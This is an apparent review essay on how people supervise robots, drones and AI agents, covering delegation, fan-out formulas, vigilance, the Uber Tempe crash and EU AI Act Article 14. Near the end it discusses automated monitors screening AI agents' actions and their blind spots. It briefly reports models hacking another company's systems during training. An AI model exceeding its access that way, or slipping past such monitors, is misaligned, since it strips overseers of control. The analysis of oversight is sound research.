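Every participant worked under three conditions. In one she managed the convoy alone, and in another RoboLeader kept the vehicles at the right distance. In the third, RoboLeader also suggested new routes and put them into effect. The researchers call this condition fully autonomous, although the participant still had to approve every route change.

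| | No help | RoboLeader spaces vehicles | RoboLeader also plans routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Awareness questions correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

Participants found more targets with RoboLeader's help. Each step up in automation reduced the workload they reported, but only the first step improved detection. The second step also handed over route planning, but participants apparently did not use the effort this saved to look for targets. The differences in awareness were too small to distinguish from chance.

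The effect of RoboLeader's help differed between people in ways the averages don't show. Wright and colleagues split participants into two groups of fifteen by their scores on a test of spatial orientation, the ability to work out directions from an imagined viewpoint. The lower scorers found more targets with each increase in help. The higher scorers found the most when RoboLeader only kept the spacing, but when it also planned routes, they found about as many as the lower scorers. Without help, the higher scorers answered 84.0 percent of the awareness questions correctly and the lower scorers 57.4 percent. RoboLeader closed most of this gap by improving the lower scorers' results, and made little difference to the higher scorers. The researchers suspect that too much automation left the more skilled operators disengaged.

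This is a reason to let operators choose how much to delegate, since one setting did not suit everyone. But the groups were small, and a second test of spatial ability, comparing rotated cubes, showed no such pattern for either detection or awareness.

The evidence on attentional control, or how well people can choose what to attend to, is weaker. Wright and colleagues conclude, mainly from eye tracking, that participants who rated themselves highly on it benefited from more automation while the others struggled. The lower scorers looked at more separate points on the screen, and their pupils stayed about the same size in all three conditions, while the higher scorers' pupils shrank as RoboLeader did more. Larger pupils can indicate greater mental effort. However, the overall differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, as did the evidence that automation affected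 their pupils differently, and their workload ratings did not differ. In an earlier RoboLeader experiment by Chen and Barnes, people with better attentional control did report lower workload, so the trait may matter, though Wright and colleagues' study doesn't establish how.

The RoboLeader experiment tests only part of the case for delegation. Participants dealt with one agent instead of three vehicles, which freed some of their attention for another task. Unlike Playbook users, they could not choose how much detail to specify. The experiment also did not measure how well they could manage the convoy if RoboLeader suddenly stopped working.

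### Whether delegation turns into monitoring

The most obvious objection to delegation is that the operator is active only while she gives instructions. Planning a search might take her two minutes, and the drones might then fly for an hour while she watches them, like any other supervisor. In the interface that Freedy and colleagues designed, the planning display "turns into a monitoring panel" when the operator sends her finished plan to the robots.

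Supporters can reply that she monitors from a better position because she knows what she asked for. If she told the drones to start at the northern end and drone 2 heads south, she can see immediately that something is wrong. Miller (2014) takes this further in *Delegation and transparency*. He argues that an operator cannot know everything the automation is doing and why, since that would usually cancel the saving in effort, so her instructions should determine what the agent reports. An operator who forbade flight over the village needs to know if the wind is pushing a drone towards it, but doesn't need a report on every turn. Similarly, Miller's earlier design required the planner to keep checking during a mission whether the plan could still succeed, and to alert the operator when it could not.

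The operator can also resume active control at any time by changing the goal, adding a constraint or taking over a single step. Delegation in this sense continues throughout the mission, and a good interface would make later instructions as easy to give as the first.

These replies work best for failures that somebody anticipated. An agent can report breaking a stated constraint, but not one the operator forgot to mention. The operator also cannot rely on the agent's report if the fault is in the part that does the checking. Delegation therefore leaves open Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarms fail.

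How well giving instructions keeps the operator informed also depends on how much detail she gives. The operator who drew drone 3's route knows where it should be, but one who only selected "search area" will have trouble telling an odd manoeuvre from a sensible one, because she never worked out the route. Delegating at the highest level saves the operator the most effort, but she also learns the least about the plan. Even detailed planning may not be enough. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment with the moving boxes, students who lined up their actions in advance were among the slowest to recover when the computer failed.

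So the objection is largely right about long missions that go well, because the operator will spend most of her time monitoring, whatever the interface. Delegation can make that monitoring easier by giving her something definite to compare events with. Experiments are needed to show whether it also helps her catch failures sooner. Trials that compare management by consent with management by exception can answer only part of that question, because their operators mostly approve plans that a machine has made.

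### Delegating to AI agents

The same view has returned in proposals for AI agents, programs built on large language models that can carry out long tasks with software tools. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines delegation to include transferring authority and responsibility, setting boundaries and making the intention clear, as well as splitting a job into parts. Its framework covers delegation from people to AI agents, between agents, and from agents to people. The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiments.

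Much of Tomašev and colleagues' proposal resembles Miller's. A request can be broad or detailed, and an agent can have narrow instructions or the freedom to set its own sub-goals. Tomašev and colleagues want the agent's freedom to depend on what is safe for the task. Sending an email or deleting a database, for example, is hard to undo, so it calls for stricter control than drafting an email. They would skip the whole procedure for short, routine, low-stakes jobs, because negotiating and checking could take more effort than the job is worth.

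Their main addition is a rule they call contract-first decomposition. The delegator hands over a task only if its result can be verified precisely. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, she divides the task further until each piece can be checked by an available method, such as an automated software test or a formal proof. Before work starts, the two sides also agree on how often the agent will report and who may inspect its work. If an intermediate result fails a check, or the agent goes over budget or stops responding, the delegator can move the task to another agent partway through.

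This is a more thorough answer to the monitoring objection than Playbook's, because it replaces much of the watching with tests that both sides agree on beforehand. It suits programming well, and a developer who gives separate jobs to several coding agents at once can use a simple form of it. It works much less well for open-ended research, which Tomašev and colleagues give as an example of work that is hard to verify. Dividing the research into checkable pieces may not help, because every piece can pass its test while the whole fails to answer the question.

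AI agents also lack the shared library that Playbook had. In Miller's system, the operator and the planner used the same library, so she could open a play and see what it included. A language model accepts ordinary sentences, which makes it far more flexible, but the operator has no list of how it will interpret them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that an agent may carry out an ambiguous request without question as long as it breaks no explicit safety rule. They want agents to recognise such requests and challenge them or ask a person to confirm. In Miller and Parasuraman's trade-off, this reduces unpredictability but increases the operator's workload, and an agent that asks too often would leave her with little benefit from delegating.

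They also ask how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They give no number and expect the answer to vary with the task and with how much reliability matters compared with cost. They warn that checking long chains of an agent's reasoning and switching between jobs both make errors harder to catch, which is close to what Squire and Parasuraman found with robots. Automatic checks can do some of this work for the operator. But if she leaves something important out of the contract, an agent can pass every check and still do the wrong thing, and she may find out only by checking the work herself.

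## The view that operators should let agents run and step in by exception

Supporters of management by exception want to spare the operator most of this checking because her attention is limited. Buying more drones doesn't give her more time to supervise them.

Suppose a drone makes a small decision every ten seconds, such as changing its height, and six of its 360 decisions in an hour are bad. If the operator has to approve each one and takes five seconds to do so, one drone takes half her time and two take all of it. In 354 of the 360 cases, her approval changes nothing. If the drone acts on its own, she only has to deal with the six bad decisions and can spend the rest of the hour on other drones, but a person or a program has to identify those six. Users of AI coding agents make a similar bet when they turn on automatic approval.

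Some robots already need very little help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) describes a robot-learning experiment in which a robot needed 21 seconds of human help in about 41 minutes on a task with a disk. The researchers estimate that one person helping ten such robots would be busy 8.5 percent of the time on that task and 30.8 percent on the most demanding of the four tasks tested. They ran only one robot, though, and note that these averages put no limit on how many robots might ask for help at once or how long they would have to wait.

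Supporters of this view can accept agents that sometimes need a person. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call complete autonomy "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They value autonomy because it frees human attention for other things, including other robots. The important measure is how long an agent can work alone compared with how much help it needs afterwards.

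### Deriving fan-out from neglect time

Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below the level the designer has chosen as acceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again.

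Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it needs the person for IT of that. Its share of her time is

IT / (NT + IT)

and the number of robots she can supervise, the fan-out (FO), is one divided by this share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time. It takes up 20 of every 140 seconds, or a seventh of her time, so she can supervise seven such drones. After dealing with drone 1, she has 120 seconds for the other six before drone 1 needs attention again. The "+ 1" in the formula stands for the drone she is dealing with now.

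| Change to the example | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 s | 20 s | 7 |
| The drones can fly alone for twice as long | 240 s | 20 s | 13 |
| The operator needs half as long for each drone | 120 s | 10 s | 13 |
| The drones can fly alone for only 20 seconds | 20 s | 20 s | 2 |

A better drone and a better interface can therefore have the same effect, but improving one of the two times may make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot instructed in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user gains nothing. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, so that it takes longer to reach the next tree. Fan-out then rises even though each robot gets less done.

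Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a slightly different formula, activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot keeps making progress after a command, including any progress while the user is still attending to it. If the drones in the example keep searching while the operator instructs them, activity time is 140 seconds and the answer is again seven. If they hover and wait instead, activity time is 120 seconds and the answer is six, because one of the seven drones is always idle. Olsen and Wood compare a car with a factory robot. A car has almost no neglect time, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot does nothing useful during a day of setup, but may then run for days or months.

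Neglect time depends on the user as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood first measured it by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it kept making progress. These times were much longer than the ones they saw when people used the robots. Users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and they often gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it to solve small problems. Similarly, an operator who checks an agent every five minutes gains little from its ability to run safely alone for an hour.

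They also split interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was only a minor part. They expected the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grew, so the formula would give too high an estimate for large teams.

Researchers still use the formula to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising fleets of drones, used it to decide how many drones to give each person. In trial runs, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds, manual control about 38, and launching a recharged drone about 5. About half of the interactions were launches, so the figures imply a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve. If every interaction had been a change of route, the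 fan-out would have been only five.

### What waiting does to fan-out

The basic formula assumes that each drone gets attention the moment it needs it. With seven drones in the example, the operator would have to work every second of the hour, and no two drones could need her at the same time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance became much worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five drones in the example would already keep the operator busy 71 percent of the time.

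Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds on average before the operator attends to it, fan-out in the example falls from seven to four, since 120 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 4. To get back to seven, the designer would have to double neglect time to 240 seconds.

Drones wait for several reasons. If drone 2 detects a threat on its route while the operator is replanning drone 1's search, it has to queue until she finishes. She then needs time to recall what drone 2 was doing and understand the problem, while it flies on. Cummings and Mitchell call this delay cognitive reorientation. They count it as part of interaction time, so it is already in the formula, but they could not measure it separately because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone and when she sent it a command, and could not detect when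 she understood its situation.

The third reason is lost situation awareness. Drone 3 may keep drifting off course even though the operator has nothing else to do, because she hasn't noticed. An unnoticed problem can go on for minutes, whereas a queued one waits only until she finishes the work ahead of it.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulated attack on air defences. Twelve people, most with military and flying experience, each supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that called for a change of plan and the other had thirteen. Each participant used one of four displays. The simplest was a table of times and targets, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth used management by exception for weapons, so the computer armed and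 fired them unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, waits in a queue 35.0 seconds, and waits due to lost awareness 263.7 seconds, though this last figure varied greatly. Counting interaction time as delay, waits due to lost awareness made up 63 percent of all delay in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into their formula, predicted fan-out fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display.

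Management by exception had the smallest drop, 36 percent, so its supporters can fairly say it did best. But handing over the weapons did not eliminate the waiting, because the operators still had to notice when a route needed changing. More help did not always reduce waiting either. People with the third display became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones, and in the busier session long queues built up late in the mission.

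These figures are rough. Only three people used each display, and the differences between displays in lost-awareness time were not statistically significant overall. The researchers counted an operator as unaware whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was not doing anything else. This would include an operator who had seen the problem and was thinking about it before selecting the drone.

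Fan-out also leaves out mistakes, because a drone that fires at the wrong target on time adds no waiting time. In what seems to be the same experiment, targets were wrongly destroyed under management by exception.

Waiting can cancel the benefit of extra machines even when each one needs little help. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) describes a simulation in which hospital staff shared deliveries with robots and also had to support them. One robot needed about 29 minutes of support a day, and four needed between 96 and 100 minutes in total, on a scale adjusted for the size of the hospital. Late deliveries were slightly more common with every robot fleet tested than with staff alone. With two robots, the increase was 0.37 percentage points overall and 0.82 points for urgent deliveries. The researchers attributed the increase mainly to the robots' need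 for human support and the resulting queues.

### Why fan-out is not a fixed human limit

Fan-out depends on the vehicles and the designer's standards as well as on the operator, so a fan-out of seven is not a fixed human limit. Cummings and Mitchell found earlier simulations in which one operator controlled anything from one to twelve aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles, depending partly on how much the vehicles could do for themselves. If the designer lets drones stray further off course before counting it as a problem, neglect time gets longer and fan-out rises, even though the drones and the operator are the same.

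The formula also treats agents as identical and independent. In practice, adding agents may not help. Olsen and Goodrich note that a third robot adds nothing to a search with only two targets, and that robots that all start from the same corner get in each other's way. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, postponing one target usually changed when the drone reached the later ones, and the computer's fix for one busy period sometimes created another.

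*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested how well the formulas worked. Twelve people supervised two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from an unfamiliar maze. The participants chose where each robot went. To pick up an object, they had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for examining a camera picture. Each session lasted eight minutes. Participants scored a point for each object fetched and lost one for each robot still in the maze at the end.

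The number of objects participants collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Participants lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, so the best team size was between four and six. They also became worse at choosing which robot to attend to next as the team grew. Interaction time was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, although Olsen and Wood had expected it to grow.

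Neglect time changed much more. People with two robots had time to keep adjusting the robots' routes. With eight, they left each robot alone until it reached its goal, and they sent robots deeper into the maze, which took longer. The basic formula therefore gave a different answer for each team size, too low with measurements from the smaller teams and in the right range only with those from teams of six or eight. A designer who tests an operator with two agents, then uses the formula to decide how many more she could handle, may badly underestimate the number.

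Adding waiting time made the predictions more consistent, but they were all too low. Cummings and Mitchell meant their formula to give an upper limit, yet the people in this experiment did best with more robots than it allowed. The predictions may be too low because the formula counts some time twice. While the operator works on drone 1, drone 2 waits in a queue, and the formula counts those seconds as both drone 1's interaction time and drone 2's waiting time. Waiting time also depends on the number of agents, so a figure measured with four drones may be wrong for three or eight.

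### When a model tells the operator where to look

Crandall and Cummings's participants could have done better with eight robots by leaving two outside. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern in sixteen more people. Only three of them held robots back. Most sent too many into the building and then spent the last minute trying to get them out.

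The researchers thought a computer might manage the operator's attention better. They built a model from the sixteen people's behaviour and used it to work out which kinds of problem an operator should deal with first in each minute of the mission. In the last three minutes, for example, sending in more robots was a low priority. The model predicted that following these priorities would have raised the average score with eight robots by nearly three points.

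They then tested the advice on twelve new people, who each supervised eight robots in three modes. In the first, the participant chose which robot to attend to. In the second, the participant still chose, but the computer highlighted the robots it recommended. In the third, the participant pressed a button marked "Next" and the computer chose the robot, although the participant could switch off a choice they disagreed with.

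Average scores were slightly lower when the computer chose than in the other two modes, but the difference was well within chance. Participants also took about 1.6 seconds longer over each interaction than when they chose for themselves. The researchers think this was partly because people who had not picked the robot needed longer to work out what was happening to it. Participants reported a lower workload in this mode, but eight of the twelve liked it least, and many found it frustrating. Eight preferred the highlighted recommendations. Several said these helped them notice robots they would otherwise have missed, though most participants did not think the advice was ideal or important.

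The model also failed because someone upgraded the computer between the two experiments, and the mouse's scroll wheel became more sensitive. People found the cities in 15 seconds instead of 20, which was enough to make the predictions wrong. Once the researchers corrected for this and for the longer interactions, the model predicted the results fairly well. A designer planning a new system would not have those corrections beforehand. Crandall and colleagues conclude that operators should be guided by such models but not required to follow them.

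In management by exception, an agent's call to the operator also determines what she looks at next, and she arrives without having followed the events that led up to the call. A queue of alerts that she must answer in a fixed order would work much like the "Next" button. Showing her which agents need help and letting her choose would probably be better. The evidence for this is mostly about what people prefer, since the highlighted recommendations did not produce higher scores either.

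### Changing the number, type and transparency of agents

Adding agents usually adds work, so it can be hard to tell whether people struggle because they have more to do or because they have to divide their attention. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, separated the two by keeping the total number of tasks the same. Twelve students worked with either one agent at a time or two at once. One agent recommended unmanned vehicles for a job, and another kept ships on course.

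When the students supervised two agents at once, their average workload on the NASA-TLX rose from 39.8 to 48.3, and their self-rated awareness on SART fell from 25.0 to 16.6. They also said it was harder to keep track of what the agents were doing. Mixing the two kinds of agent raised workload slightly, from 42.7 to 45.4, but lowered awareness only when the students watched both kinds at once. The fan-out formula has no term for the effect of mixing, because it assumes that seven agents of one kind are as easy to supervise as seven different ones.

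In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues varied transparency, which is how much an agent shows about how it works and why it makes its decisions. One version of the vehicle program gave only its recommendations, and a more transparent version also showed the calculations behind them. With more transparency, 22 students reported less workload and better awareness, and their accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 percent. This time, mixing the types of agent made no statistically reliable difference.

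The gain in accuracy is encouraging for management by exception, since an operator who can see an agent's reasons should understand a problem faster when the agent alerts her. However, the more transparent version of the ship program also analysed the abnormal readings and helped with the diagnosis, so some of the gain may have come from this help rather than from seeing how the agent worked.

The evidence that awareness worsens with each extra drone is weaker than it might seem. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, had five military helicopter pilots assign tasks to up to seven drones in a simulator. The pilots were occasionally told to look at a particular drone, and an eye tracker recorded how long they took to find it. The median time rose from 0.48 seconds with two drones to 0.80 with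 three, but fell to 0.54 with four and was 0.67 with seven.

Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to be able to keep track of five to seven drones, but conclude that the limit is lower. However, none of the differences was statistically significant. The pilots also always started with few drones and received more as they went on, so they had more practice by the time they had seven. The recordings of individual errors are more informative. Pilots who had lost track of a drone often looked first at another one, typically one they had dealt with recently. A drone that has run without trouble for a long time may therefore be the hardest to find when the pilot has to intervene.

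Different kinds of vehicle can also place different demands on operators. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared a self-driving ground vehicle with an autonomous drone. Eighteen people watched one or the other in short simulations in which up to three other vehicles suddenly converged on it. They monitored the hazards using screens, a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, or both.

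Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone than with the ground vehicle. When they used only the screens, their average SART awareness score was 16.0 for the drone and 21.3 for the ground vehicle. The vest raised awareness scores for both vehicles without a measurable increase in workload, even when the screens were off. Operators might therefore notice an alert they can feel even while they are watching another agent.

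The comparison between vehicles is not quite fair, because hazards could come from fourteen positions at three heights around the drone, but from only eight positions at a single height around the ground vehicle. No participant had to watch both vehicles at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much switching between them impairs performance. Participants rated their own awareness after trials in which a tone announced the danger about ten seconds after the start. Wang and colleagues did not test whether people would notice a hazard after an uneventful hour, or what they would do if the alert never came.

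## The view that safety should not depend on people watching

Sceptics about supervision think designers should never rely on people to notice a fault that an agent doesn't report. They would still have people choose the tasks, examine results and answer for what happens. Bainbridge wanted automatic protection against failures that develop within seconds, and the sceptics want it for slower failures too. Having several minutes to respond doesn't help an operator who hasn't noticed the problem, as happened in Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation.

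### Whether the fault lies in the person or the task

Researchers usually treat the vigilance decrement as a loss of capacity in the person watching, though they disagree about whether the cause is exhaustion or boredom. *In search of vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that it is more realistic to speak of a rise in "invigilance" when people are made to monitor something. Hancock's subtitle describes such phenomena as iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. On this view, engineers and experimenters produce the decrement through the tasks they set, then mistake it for a fixed human defect. Hancock suggests that vigilance may be one example of a wider tendency to create new psychological phenomena by exposing people to new technology.

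The distinction affects what a company should do when an operator stares at a quiet map for an hour and misses a drone drifting off course. The company might hire people who can concentrate for longer if her capacity is the problem. But if the task is the problem, most other people would have missed the drone too, and the company should change the job. Hancock's argument doesn't show that the job should be eliminated, since a better-designed task might hold her attention.

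Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that human cognition makes perfect sustained attention theoretically impossible. But no safeguard is perfect, so the sceptics still need to show that people lapse often enough to make watching a poor one.

People who hold this view also have to account for evidence that motivation helps operators stay attentive. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) cites an experiment by Massar and colleagues in which people did better at a vigilance task, and kept at it longer, when they were rewarded for doing well. But Chong and Baldwin also expect rewards to lose their effect as people get used to them. A company could probably improve its operators' attention by rewarding it, but it would be relying on an incentive that may wear off.

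### How well airline pilots monitor

Airlines have worked hard to make monitoring effective. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so absorbed by a burned-out indicator light that they didn't notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines then gave one of the two pilots the job of monitoring, which includes calling out as the aircraft nears each assigned altitude. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) measured how reliably pilots do this.

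Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours each, monitored flights in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot monitored two arrivals and one approach, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average. On an arrival, the aircraft descends through a published series of altitudes, so the pilot must start watching for the next one as soon as she calls out the last. On an approach, the controller assigns altitudes one at a time, which gives her breaks. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or something else.

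The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made them all. They did not get worse over the course of a flight, so the vigilance decrement cannot explain the misses. Other duties explain some of them, since pilots made 82 percent of the callouts when they were only monitoring but 42 percent when they were talking or using the equipment.

Mind wandering seems to explain other missed callouts. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 36 percent of the time. On arrivals, they made 68 percent of the callouts that came just before a report of unrelated thoughts and 91 percent of those just before a report of thinking about the flight. On approaches the pattern reversed, apparently because they saved most of their mind wandering for the breaks.

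The monitoring role itself also seemed to make pilots' minds wander more. Under the highest level of automation, both pilots were mostly watching the aircraft, yet participants reported unrelated thoughts 41 percent of the time when they were officially monitoring and 21 percent when they were flying. This somewhat supports the hands-on view, since people may pay more attention to a flight they consider their own.

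The title *Vigilance impossible* overstates the result, because the pilots made three-quarters of their callouts. The flights were also too short to show what happens after several hours. The pilots were highly experienced and knew that experimenters were watching, so training and motivation did not prevent misses. UC Santa Barbara's press release, *Mission Impossible?*, goes further than the title and claims that people are unlikely to improve however carefully they are selected or trained. Casner and Schooler did not test this, and they suggest that people might learn to limit their mind wandering to safer moments. Still, a person who misses one callout in four is a poor safeguard when there is no backup.

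### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one operator in the driver's seat. Uber required the operator to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

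| Seconds before impact | What the automation did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
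| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Steered left |

The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had also not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to stop the vehicle braking violently at false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the software relied on the operator.

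The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had put very little else in place to protect Herzberg if the operator failed to respond.

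The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in seventeen and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

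About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. A tablet had simplified the second person's note-taking, so the company gave that job to the remaining operator. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught eighteen operators breaking its phone rules. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance.

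The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to deal with complacency, which here means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips round the same route, so the NTSB should not have put the operator first. A fair reply is that streaming a show is a choice, unlike the passing lapses of Casner and Schooler's pilots. But Uber had already caught many other operators using their phones, so it had good reason to expect that some would not be watching when the software failed.

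### What could replace watching

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also brought back the second person and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The sceptics would put most of their trust in the braking changes.

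A machine check is a separate device or program that can block a dangerous action or respond to a hazard. It is most useful when it doesn't share the main system's weaknesses. Uber's emergency response depended on the same faulty tracking that had caused the problem, whereas Volvo's braking used its own sensors and software. Suppose a pilot misses one callout in four and an automatic alert misses one in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same callout only once in 400. If the same conditions cause both to miss, the alert may help much less.

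A safe stop moves the agent to a low-risk state when it detects a serious fault or gets no answer from the operator. Uber's vehicle, for example, would warn the operator when it was about to leave its mapped area, then gradually slow down if she didn't take over. A drone would have to land somewhere suitable. For a software agent, stopping halfway through moving customer records might be worse than finishing, so its designers also need to give it a way to undo the work.

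Limits on where an agent may act can make its mistakes less harmful even if nobody notices them. Uber's software would engage only on mapped routes, but Uber relied on the operator to keep the vehicle off the road in heavy snow. A coding agent can be limited in a similar way by giving it a copy of the customer database and no password for the real one. Even strict limits can fail. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

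People can also review selected cases instead of watching everything. A program might flag an agent's work as suspicious, and a reviewer would then read the record of that work. She can take her time, and she knows which case to examine. If the program selects well, she should also find problems often enough to keep looking for them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures for a system of this kind in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor screened every action beforehand, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system examined the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About fifty cases a week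 reached a person. People could hardly have checked everything by hand, since human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much the system screens rather than how well it works. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything harmful or that the monitor misses most of their harmful actions. If the software gives a dangerous case a low priority, people may never see it.

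Reviewers could estimate how many bad cases were missed by also reading a random sample of unflagged cases. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a hundred is bad. Ruling out a rate of one in 47,000 with the same confidence would take about 141,000 cases, so sampling reveals little about very rare failures. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could at least let them check its figures independently.

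### When machine checks fail and someone must answer

Supporters of human supervision can reply that machine checks fail too. Uber's one-second delay, for example, was meant to prevent unnecessary braking. Making a check less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real dangers. Designers also have to anticipate what a check should look for. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks but had not prepared its software nearly as well.

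A person can sometimes recognise a danger that no designer thought of. Uber's vehicles had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. The software and the operators together must have handled these encounters safely. This is a good reason to keep the operator until better protection is in place, but it doesn't justify switching off a working brake because an operator is present.

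The other reply is that someone must be accountable for the outcome. In Miller's account of delegation, for example, the supervisor remains responsible for what her agents do. But a person can be accountable for a system without watching it continuously. An executive who approves switching off a vehicle's automatic brakes can be accountable for that decision without sitting in the vehicle.

Having a person on watch can obscure who made the important decisions. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (November 2019) reported that prosecutors had found Uber not criminally liable, while police were still investigating the crash. The police had said that the operator was watching television and that the crash was "entirely avoidable". The operator was the obvious person to blame, although the company had decided on the vehicle's staffing, brakes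 and checks.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications and those that serve as safety components in certain products. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

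As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

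Article 14 does not require constant monitoring, and its provision for a safe stop is close to what the sceptics want. It is weaker where it requires systems to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. The pilots in Casner and Schooler's study knew that monitoring was their job and still missed a quarter of the callouts. Warning overseers about over-reliance will not by itself make oversight effective, so providers should also test whether overseers catch realistic faults.

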